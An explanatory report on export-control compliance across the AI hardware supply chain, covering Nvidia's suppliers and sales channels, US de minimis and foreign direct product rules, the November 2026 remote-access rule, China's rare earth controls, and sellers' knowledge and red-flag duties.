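# Export-control compliance across supplier tiers for AI hardware

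## Who sells to whom in the AI hardware supply chain?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and know-how a seller may send abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has applied broad controls to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to the machines that make those chips. Each seller must comply for each sale. Few of these goods go straight from maker to user. A chip may pass through a designer, a factory, an assembler, a server maker and two or three traders, and each of these firms usually knows only the companies it buys from and sells to.

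Nvidia, a Californian company, is the largest designer of AI chips, and its supply chain shows how the industry is organised. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products. It owns no chip factory and hires other firms for every stage of manufacture.

### From design to installed server

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip it first developed for video games. *Business*, the opening chapter of Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, names the company's main suppliers. A reader can use those names to trace one GPU of the Blackwell generation, which made up most of Nvidia's shipments in mid-2026, from one firm to the next.

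Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. It buys blank wafers, chemicals, and lithography and etching machines from firms with which Nvidia may have no dealings. Some of these materials and production steps have very few suppliers worldwide. Those suppliers are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among other countries, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

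The processor also needs fast memory right beside it. Nvidia buys memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. These firms supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI accelerators, which stacks several memory chips on top of one another. TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts them side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

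Nvidia hires contract manufacturers to assemble, test and package its final products. It names Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet. At this stage the packaged GPU goes onto a circuit board. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell puts several boards into a cabinet with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. The bigger Blackwell systems fill a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled unit. The owner or a hired integrator then installs the machines in a data centre. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia was shipping racks of Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in November to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, all of which sell computing power to others.

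Two features of this chain complicate compliance. First, some firms operate at more than one tier. Samsung makes both wafers and memory, and Hon Hai assembles products for Nvidia while also building servers for cloud companies. Second, Nvidia may buy memory, substrates and some components itself, but it says its suppliers procure most of the raw materials, so it has no contract with the firms that make most of what goes into a GPU.

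### Four routes to the user

Some users buy AI chips from Nvidia, some from server makers, and some through distributors and resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study by Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Distributors and resellers carry both loose cards and finished servers, so a buyer has four routes in all.

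The two longest routes run through distributors, which are wholesalers that buy in bulk and rarely sell to users. A distributor sells to resellers, and a reseller sells to the company or university that wants the hardware. On the first route, accelerators are sold as cards, which the buyer or an integrator plugs into a server. On the second, they are sold in complete servers, which adds a step because a server maker buys the chips from Nvidia and sells the finished machine to the distributor. On the third, the user orders directly from the server maker, whether Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. On the fourth, the user buys directly from Nvidia, though another firm may still handle the goods, since some of Nvidia's direct buyers hire outside integrators to complete their systems.

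These channels differ greatly in how many firms a regulator or compliance officer would have to watch. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers below them are numerous, small and spread around the world.

About half of Nvidia's sales are to the largest cloud and internet companies, which it calls "hyperscale" customers. According to Nvidia's accounts, they made up $48.7 billion of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or 51%, and secwatch.observer gives $60.1 billion for the following quarter, or 52%. The share for all cloud companies must be higher, but the accounts do not give it, because Nvidia groups smaller AI clouds with industrial firms and other enterprises. The figures also do not show whether cloud companies bought from Nvidia directly or from a server maker.

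Nvidia's sales are so large that even a minor channel can carry a lot of hardware. One per cent of its latest quarterly revenue is almost $1.2 billion. A distributor handling a tenth of that would pass on more than $100 million worth of hardware in three months, in lots that resellers could divide further.

In its August report to US securities regulators, Nvidia (2026) defines direct customers as those "who purchase products directly from NVIDIA". They include makers of add-in cards, distributors, server manufacturers, system integrators, cloud companies and developers of AI models. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through its direct customers. This group also includes cloud companies and model developers, as well as AI clouds, enterprises and public bodies. The terms apply to each purchase, so the same cloud company may be a direct customer in one order and an indirect customer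 in another.

The difference between direct and indirect customers matters because Nvidia has better information about its direct customers. It can see its sales to each of them in its own invoices. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, three direct customers brought in 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. For the previous fiscal year, *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's annual accounts, lists two direct customers at 22% and 14%. Nvidia can only estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It reports that some indirect customers individually account for 10% or more of revenue, so the uncertainty affects large buyers as well as small ones.

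Some companies beyond the indirect customers use the hardware without ever taking possession of it. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI research company contributed "a meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. That company may decide what the chips are used for, but its name need not appear on any of their shipping documents.

### Counting tiers

Supply-chain specialists use tiers to describe how far a company is from a chosen reference firm. Companies that deal directly with the reference firm form tier one, companies that deal with those form tier two, and so on. Upstream firms supply inputs to the reference firm, and downstream firms buy, resell or use its products. A company's tier number depends on which firm is the reference, as the table shows for a server that reaches its user through a distributor and a reseller.

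| Firm | Counted from Nvidia | Counted from the toolmaker | Counted from the reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of parts for chipmaking tools | Upstream, tier 3 | Upstream, tier 1 | Upstream, tier 6 |
| Toolmaker | Upstream, tier 2 | Reference firm | Upstream, tier 5 |
| TSMC | Upstream, tier 1 | Downstream, tier 1 | Upstream, tier 4 |
| Nvidia | Reference firm | Downstream, tier 2 | Upstream, tier 3 |
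| Server maker | Downstream, tier 1 | Downstream, tier 3 | Upstream, tier 2 |
| Distributor | Downstream, tier 2 | Downstream, tier 4 | Upstream, tier 1 |
| Reseller | Downstream, tier 3 | Downstream, tier 5 | Reference firm |
| User | Downstream, tier 4 | Downstream, tier 6 | Downstream, tier 1 |

A supplier's tier depends on who buys its product, not where the product is shipped. SK Hynix is a tier-one supplier of Nvidia because Nvidia buys its memory stacks, even though TSMC puts them into the package.

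Export law mostly concerns where an item will end up and what someone will do with it there. It therefore treats a second-tier supplier as a seller, with a legal duty that attaches to what it sells. Much of the writing on supply chains is instead about where goods came from. A chocolate company, for example, wants to know which farms grew its cocoa, and certification schemes for such commodities trace goods back through everyone who handled them.

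The parts maker in the first row is three tiers above Nvidia. It sells, say, vacuum valves, and its export-control problem lies with the toolmaker that buys them and the chip factories that buy the toolmaker's machines. The US chip rules of 2022 require a licence for certain items when the seller intends them for the production of advanced chips in China, or of the equipment that makes such chips. Whether a valve needs a licence can therefore depend on the plans of the toolmaker or the chip factories. Nvidia faces the same difficulty with the distributors, resellers and users below it. Each firm in the table has a different part of the chain to worry about.

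### The rules in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which items BIS controls, and for which destinations, users and uses.

A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. The seller applies, and BIS reviews the application with officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. The 2022 rules set a "presumption of denial" for advanced chips bound for China. Officials told GAO that applicants had to provide enough evidence to overcome this presumption, case by case.

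BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom a seller may not send controlled goods without a licence. A committee from several departments adds parties it judges to have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. In 2023, for example, BIS added 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced semiconductors. Because the list identifies parties by name, it helps a seller only as far as the seller knows who its buyers are.

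The chip controls themselves date from 7 October 2022, when BIS released a rule covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment to make such chips. BIS said it was worried that China could use these chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. For years the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but a month before the rule, the President's National Security Advisor set a new goal of keeping as large a lead as possible. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, says the controls limit access by China and some other countries to advanced chips made with US inputs and technology, but that China has kept finding ways to acquire them.

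BIS has changed which sales need a licence several times since. In October 2023 it tightened the performance limits and extended licensing for advanced chips to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also extended licensing to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. In January 2025 the government published a rule that would have required licences for data-centre chips worldwide, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule. Limited sales to China have since resumed. By August 2026 Nvidia had licences to ship small amounts of the H200, an older accelerator, to particular Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and these shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

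Much AI hardware never crosses the US border, so controls that stopped there would do little. A server can go from a factory in Taiwan to a reseller in Malaysia without passing through an American port. The EAR therefore also cover reexports and in-country transfers. A reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as when the Malaysian reseller ships the server to Thailand. An in-country transfer changes the item's holder or use within one foreign country, such as when the reseller supplies the server to a Malaysian data centre. Avellar and Grunewald treat export, reexport and in-country transfer together for most purposes. They also quote the principle behind these rules, "the law follows the goods", from US government guidance to foreign companies. A foreign reseller that breaks the rules is itself liable. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority,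 but criminal punishment requires an indictment and, usually, an extradition.

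## How far along the chain do export rules apply?

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, is the legal basis for the principle that the law follows the goods. It covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located". A network card made in Oregon is still subject to the EAR after a German distributor sells it to a reseller in Thailand, even if the reseller has never dealt with an American firm. The EAR also cover everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through from one foreign country to another.

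Foreign-made goods, such as accelerators from TSMC, also fall under the EAR if they meet either of two tests. The first is based on how much controlled US content the product contains, and the second on the technology, software and machines used to make it.

A product that meets one of them is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the type of item, the destination, the buyer and the use. For example, a Taiwanese-made accelerator bound for a Japanese university is subject to the EAR, but the seller will usually need no licence.

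### Counting US content

The de minimis rule leaves out foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content. The maker or reseller calculates that share as follows:

US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

For most destinations, a foreign-made product is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for a few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea.

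Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a storage server that sells for $100,000 and contains $18,000 of controlled US parts. Suppose also that the server is too slow for any of the stricter rules on advanced computers. Its US share is 18%, so the company can ship it to India without regard to the EAR. The same server is under the EAR if it is going to Iran. Small changes in the facts can also alter the answer for destinations with the 25% limit:

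| Case | Controlled US content | Value of server | US share | Under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original server | $18,000 | $100,000 | 18% | No |
| Market price of the server falls | $18,000 | $70,000 | 25.7% | Yes |
| Company finds that another $8,000 of parts are controlled | $26,000 | $100,000 | 26% | Yes |
| Destination for which only $6,000 of the parts need a licence | $6,000 | $100,000 | 6% | No |

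The last row reflects how BIS defines "controlled". A US part counts only if it would need a licence when shipped by itself to the finished product's destination country. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation for each destination with different licence requirements. It can skip the calculation if the finished server would need no licence for that destination.

To do the calculation, the company must identify the parts of US origin and find each one's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that shows which controls apply. It then checks whether that code requires a licence for the destination. It also needs a fair market price for each controlled part, which is usually what it paid. If it bought the part at a special price from an affiliated company, it must use the price an unrelated customer would pay. Software sold with the server and configured for it can also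 count, but US technology used only to design or produce the server does not.

The server maker knows the prices of its parts, but it depends on suppliers for their origin and classification. A part may come through a distributor that knows neither. A supplier can also move production of a component from Malaysia to Texas, which would raise the server's US share even if its design has not changed. BIS still makes the seller responsible for calculating that share, and the seller must keep a record of its method.

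For some products the threshold is zero, so any amount of the specified US content brings them under the EAR. This applies to foreign-made computers that exceed a set speed, contain certain US-origin chips, and are going to particular countries. It also applies to some chipmaking equipment, encryption technology, some jet-engine technology, and products with US military or satellite parts that are going to arms-embargoed countries.

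### Chips made with US technology

A chip with no American parts can still be subject to the EAR, because a foreign direct product rule can cover a foreign-made item if its maker used US technology, software or equipment. The rule for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h), has three conditions, and the third no longer excludes much.

1. **The item.** It must be an advanced chip, a computer or other product that contains one, or a closely related item on BIS's control list.
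2. **How someone made it.** The item must be the "direct product" of US technology or software in one of 27 listed classes. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
3. **Where it is going.** The seller must know that the item is going to "any location worldwide", either by itself or inside most kinds of larger product.

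TSMC, for example, makes Nvidia accelerators using machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. If one of those machines is essential to making the chip and is a product of the listed US technology, the chip meets the second condition, regardless of the machine's share of the chip's cost. A server maker can get below a 25% threshold by replacing American parts, but to avoid meeting this condition, a foundry would have to replace the American technology in its production line.

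Under the October 2023 update (BIS, 2023), the third condition covered only goods for countries of concern and for companies headquartered there. The BIS *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, a worldwide licensing plan that the government never enforced, gave section 734.9(h) worldwide scope. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew most of the plan but kept that scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

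The worldwide scope matters most for goods that stop in a third country. Under the 2023 wording, a Taiwanese-made accelerator sold to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia could fall outside this rule, because Malaysia was not among the countries it listed. Now the accelerator is subject to the EAR from the first sale and remains so if the Malaysian company resells it. The wider scope gives BIS a basis for requiring licences for such sales.

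Other foreign direct product rules depend on who takes part in a sale. For some parties on the Entity List, certain foreign-made items come under the EAR when the seller knows that the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the final user. The same applies if the item will go into a part or machine that the listed party has ordered. A Korean component maker may come under US rules because of its customer's customer. "Knowledge" includes more than certainty, as the next section explains.

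A buyer several steps from the foundry may not know what equipment made a chip. BIS therefore offers a model certificate, in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR if later sales met the conditions of a foreign direct product rule. Any firm in the chain can ask an earlier one for the certificate, and a group of affiliated firms can sign a single copy. The certificate is optional and does not replace the buyer's own checks. Its wording can also be out of date. In August 2026, BIS's model wording for advanced computing still described the narrower set of destinations from 2023, although the rule already said "worldwide".

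### Licences for five more countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips and related items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applied immediately while BIS collected comments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

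The new requirement adds to those for China and other countries of concern, and it applies to sales within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian reseller now generally needs a licence to supply an AI server to a Malaysian data centre or to ship it to Thailand, even if the reseller has no reason to suspect that the server will end up in China.

BIS made an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary could qualify, but a Malaysian-owned cloud company buying for itself could not. According to Morrison Foerster, the US-headquartered company must be the final recipient or user, and the firm that exports, reexports or transfers the goods must report the transaction. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

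This exception makes ownership part of the licensing decision. A distributor in Singapore cannot rely on its customer's address, because two customers in the same building may have parents in different countries. If the customer is another reseller, the distributor also has to find out who will ultimately receive the server. The rule separately tightens the checks that foundries and packagers make on chip designers.

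### Data centres with Chinese customers

Controls that follow the goods leave a gap when the hardware stays in one country and the user connects from another. A Chinese company could rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre without anyone shipping a chip to China. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley, which recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the November rule leaves BIS's earlier position partly in place but greatly narrows it.

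The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, still applies to the hardware. A firm needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts for an online shop or social network.

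A "large amount" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A single chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by length makes speeds for different number lengths comparable, since many chips work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips.

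Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H100s needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers with eight H100s each. Newer hardware reaches the limit with fewer GPUs. A Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so a Chinese customer renting five such racks would be over the limit.

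An operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a cluster between buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, neither site alone exceeds the threshold, but the two together do. Unlinked centres could apparently each stay below the limit. They would be more useful for running many copies of a finished model than for training one large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

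BIS also closed off two other ways around the control, one of which is to build the chips into another product. Morrison Foerster calls the new control a "see-through" provision because it still applies to a covered US-origin chip after a foreign company puts it in its own product. A $30,000 accelerator in a $200,000 machine makes up 15% of the value, which is below the 25% limit that would normally apply. Resellers cannot use that limit when anyone in the supply chain knows that the chip is going to a use that section 744.24 restricts. The new control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which BIS controls under other rules.

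Buying chips for a permitted use and changing the use later does not necessarily avoid the rules, because a change of use can count as an in-country transfer even if the chips never move. Suppose a Thai operator installs 1,000 H100s for local customers in January and rents them all to a Chinese company in June. The rental requires a licence, and the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get it. The original seller's duty depends on what it knew when it sold the chips, but the operator's duty continues for as long as it has them.

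Data centres already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave the operators reason to think their business was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users "contestable". A court may have to decide how far BIS can apply its new reading to chips that companies bought under the old one.

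### China's 0.1% rule

China, like the United States, now claims control over goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced controls on foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) likens the rule to both US tests because one part measures Chinese content and another covers production with Chinese technology.

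China's rare earth export controls set a content limit of 0.1% of a product's value, compared with 25% under the main US rule. A $1,000 product would reach China's limit with $1 of the listed Chinese materials. However, the limit applies to a narrow set of foreign-made products. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) lists four categories of permanent magnets and seven of sputtering targets, which are blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films on wafers. The Chinese inputs that count toward the limit are 13 categories of metals and alloys.

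Under the rule, a Japanese company that makes a listed target with Chinese metal would need MOFCOM's permission to sell it to a foundry in Taiwan. Whether the rule also applies to finished electronics is less clear. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says, in a summary accompanying its translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), that the controls cover chip- and AI-related devices that contain such magnets or target materials. Jones Day describes them as controls on the magnets and targets themselves, as does White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. If the law firms are right, the rule would affect a server maker mainly through its suppliers, such as firms that buy magnets for disk drives and cooling fans.

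The technology test has no minimum share. It covers the listed metals, magnets and targets when a foreign company makes them with Chinese technology for steps such as mining and smelting, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. China is also stricter about passing information down the chain. BIS's certificate is voluntary, but ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* says that anyone who transfers a controlled item must give the next recipient a compliance notification letter. Buyers would then learn about the Chinese rules even if they had never dealt with a Chinese supplier.

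These controls on foreign-made goods are not yet in force. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives 11 January as the new starting date. Firms that may need a licence therefore have a reason to trace their rare earths now, although the two governments could postpone the controls again.

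### Objections to the reach of US rules

Companies have complained about the cost and complexity of the US rules since the first chip controls. In 2023 BIS published its answers to 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that smaller companies, and even large foreign ones, might break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another said the rule affected tens of millions of components, software and other items.

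BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified some of the calculations and added guidance on warning signs. These changes help a company classify a chip, but they do much less for a foreign reseller that has to establish which technology was used to make the chip and who owns its customer. For such a firm, refusing the sale may be the cheapest choice even when the sale is legal.

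A member of Congress passed on a constituent's different concern that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared the worry about putting US companies at a disadvantage and wanted controls to be as focused as possible. The foreign direct product rule partly addresses this concern, because a foreign chip designer whose foundry uses American equipment faces the same restrictions as Nvidia. But the rule also gives foundries and their customers a reason to look for equipment without US technology, and the concern will become stronger if they find it.

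Commenters also asked BIS for longer notice so that they could prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, though it did give 30 days' notice for most of its 2023 changes. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with a 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

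Foreign governments object because the rules restrict trade between companies on their territory. Allies and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the US government decided not to enforce it. BIS sometimes relaxes its rules when another country adopts similar controls. For example, it waives one zero threshold for chipmaking equipment if the country that first exports the machine also controls it, as Japan and the Netherlands now do. BIS has taken a harder line with the new rule. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, and companies involved could be added to the Entity List. BIS (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

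That defence does not help a company subject to two legal systems. BIS states that complying with the EAR does not release a firm from its duties under foreign law. If China's rule takes effect, a company outside both countries could need a Chinese licence for its materials and an American one for its product. The two authorities may also have opposing aims. BIS is trying to keep advanced computing out of the hands of China's military, while MOFCOM, according to Mayer Brown, plans stricter reviews of items for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

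## What must a seller know about the buyers behind its buyer?

Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on a user the seller has never met. US law requires the seller to act on what it knows and to ask questions when something looks wrong, but not to trace every later sale. For advanced chips, the seller must also find out who owns the buyer.

### What counts as knowledge

In the EAR, BIS defines "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" mean the same thing as "knowledge."

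Suppose a reseller in Taiwan asks a server maker for manuals in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not, and for a warranty valid in Shenzhen. The sales manager cannot be certain that the servers are going to China but is likely aware of a high probability that they are. Shipping them anyway would be conscious disregard. It would be deliberate avoidance if the manager had told the reseller beforehand not to mention destinations.

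The definition has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog points out that US anti-bribery law has used the same "high probability" standard since 1988, mainly in cases where a company's agent pays the bribe. A chip maker that never asks where its distributor's servers go is in much the same position as a company that never asks how its agent wins contracts.

### When the seller has to ask

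A red flag is a sign that a transaction may break the rules. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "know your customer" guidance, gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If the seller sees no red flags, it can generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to verify it.

When a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and reassess the whole transaction in light of the answers. If a bakery ordering lasers turns out to use them to cut cake moulds, for example, the sale can go ahead. If the seller still has concerns, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. A seller that ships without resolving the red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

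BIS also forbids firms to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a company cannot claim ignorance just because its compliance department never saw a message sent to a salesperson.

### Civil and criminal liability

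Some violations do not require knowledge. BIS's *Part 764* makes it unlawful to do anything the EAR prohibit, or to cause or aid someone else's violation, and neither provision mentions the violator's state of mind. Other provisions forbid selling, moving, financing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and acting with intent to evade the rules. A crime requires wilfulness, which broadly means knowing the conduct was unlawful, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

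The main court ruling on civil liability is *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2017 BIS accused the courier FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to Entity List recipients in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the listed name, even when the address was identical or nearly so. FedEx settled, then sued, arguing that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it.

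The court disagreed. Congress had required wilfulness for crimes but no particular mental state for civil aiding and abetting, and BIS had removed the word "knowingly" from its own regulation in the 1980s. The ruling is narrower than it may appear because Congress has barred the usual form of court review for export controls. FedEx therefore had to show an extreme error by the agency, a challenge the court called "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 1993, applying the ordinary standard of review, the same court had upheld strict liability for "causing" a violation.

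A violator's state of mind still affects the penalty. BIS treats wilfulness, recklessness and a pattern of misconduct as aggravating factors. It often responds to isolated or good-faith mistakes with a warning letter or no action.

### When a reseller diverts the goods

Suppose a Californian company sells servers to a Japanese distributor, and the sale needs no licence. The distributor sells them to a Taiwanese reseller, which ships them to China without a licence. The reseller has broken US law, and it has committed a separate violation if it lied about its plans in a statement for the export paperwork. The Californian company's liability depends mostly on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip designers and server builders are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the goods.

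Small changes in the facts can change the maker's position:

| What happened | The maker's likely position |
|---|---|
| The distributor named a believable user, and nothing else looked odd | Not liable for the diversion |
| The distributor could not say who would use the servers, and the maker shipped without asking | At risk, because it ignored a red flag |
| The reseller told one of the maker's salespeople that the servers were for China | Liable, if BIS attributes the salesperson's knowledge to the company |
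| The maker learned of the diversion after the sale, then repaired the servers | Liable for the repair, even if the sale was lawful |

The result in the first row is uncertain. Causing or aiding a violation requires no knowledge, so BIS could in theory argue that an innocent maker aided the reseller by supplying the goods. The FedEx ruling does not settle this, because FedEx carried the unlawful shipments itself, while the maker here made a lawful sale two steps earlier. A maker that followed BIS's guidance would have a good argument against a penalty but not a formal defence, since BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR".

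In a comparable case under US sanctions on Iran, the Treasury Department penalised Epsilon Electronics, an American company, for sales to a foreign distributor that resold most or all of the goods in Iran. Epsilon argued that nobody had proved its goods reached Iran. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Finds Part of OFAC Penalty Arbitrary, Capricious* (2017) reports that the court held it was enough that Epsilon had reason to know the goods were intended for Iran, whether or not they arrived. Epsilon's website had a photo gallery of its products labelled "Iran".

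Innocent sellers have more protection under the Iran sanctions. *Epsilon Electronics*, by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that an exporter has a defence if it could not reasonably have known about the resale. The law firm Willkie (2016) describes an "inventory exception" for goods sold into a distributor's general stock, which does not apply if the distributor sells mainly to Iran. The exception also excludes goods on BIS's control list, so AI chips could not qualify for a similar exception on the same terms.

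### Red flags for AI chips

Since 2023, BIS has added several red flags for the chip industry to its general list. One is an order from a distributor when the seller does not know who will own or use the goods. BIS says that sellers of advanced chips would typically know this, so not knowing is itself suspicious. Another is a request to install, repair or upgrade equipment when the seller has reason to doubt that earlier owners had the necessary licence.

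On 13 May 2025 the agency published 11 more in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

1. The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
2. The customer did receive some before then, but has received far more since.
3. The customer gives only a home address, and the order is too large for personal use.
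4. The customer or the company receiving the shipment has almost no online presence, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
5. The seller cannot find out where the chips will go, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
6. The named recipient is in a business that has no need for many AI chips, such as freight forwarding.
7. The customer's address is the same as, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list.
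8. The user's address belongs to a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
9. The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips require a licence.
10. The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers.
11. A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

The first two apply to almost every customer whose purchases have grown since 2022, including most of the AI cloud industry. They help a seller decide whom to look at first, but are weak evidence that a particular buyer is a smuggler. The tenth is more informative, because a data centre without enough electricity cannot run the servers it has ordered.

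BIS also recommends that sellers check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, and ask for a signed statement naming the user and the intended use. The seller should get written confirmation from the data centre that the user may operate there, and ideally visit the site or hire an independent auditor. Data centres with more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny. That is roughly 1,000 eight-GPU H100 servers, at about 10 kilowatts each. The remote-access limit of November 2026 is about 95 such servers, so a seller that examines only sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that matter under the newer rule.

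When the customer is a reseller, BIS suggests asking for the next customer's name and address, the name of the user if known, and the location of each company's headquarters or ultimate parent. The reseller should also promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to its own customers. A distributor that buys for stock may not have a next customer yet, in which case the maker has to rely on the distributor to ask these questions later.

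BIS presents these checks as good practice, and companies may use their own forms. In guidance on goods reaching Russia, BIS similarly recommends that banks review their customers and, "where appropriate, customers' customers".

### Where the buyer's parent has its headquarters

Under BIS's headquarters test, a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China, wherever the buyer itself is. The seller therefore needs a licence to supply a German subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, even if the subsidiary has only German staff and runs its servers in Frankfurt.

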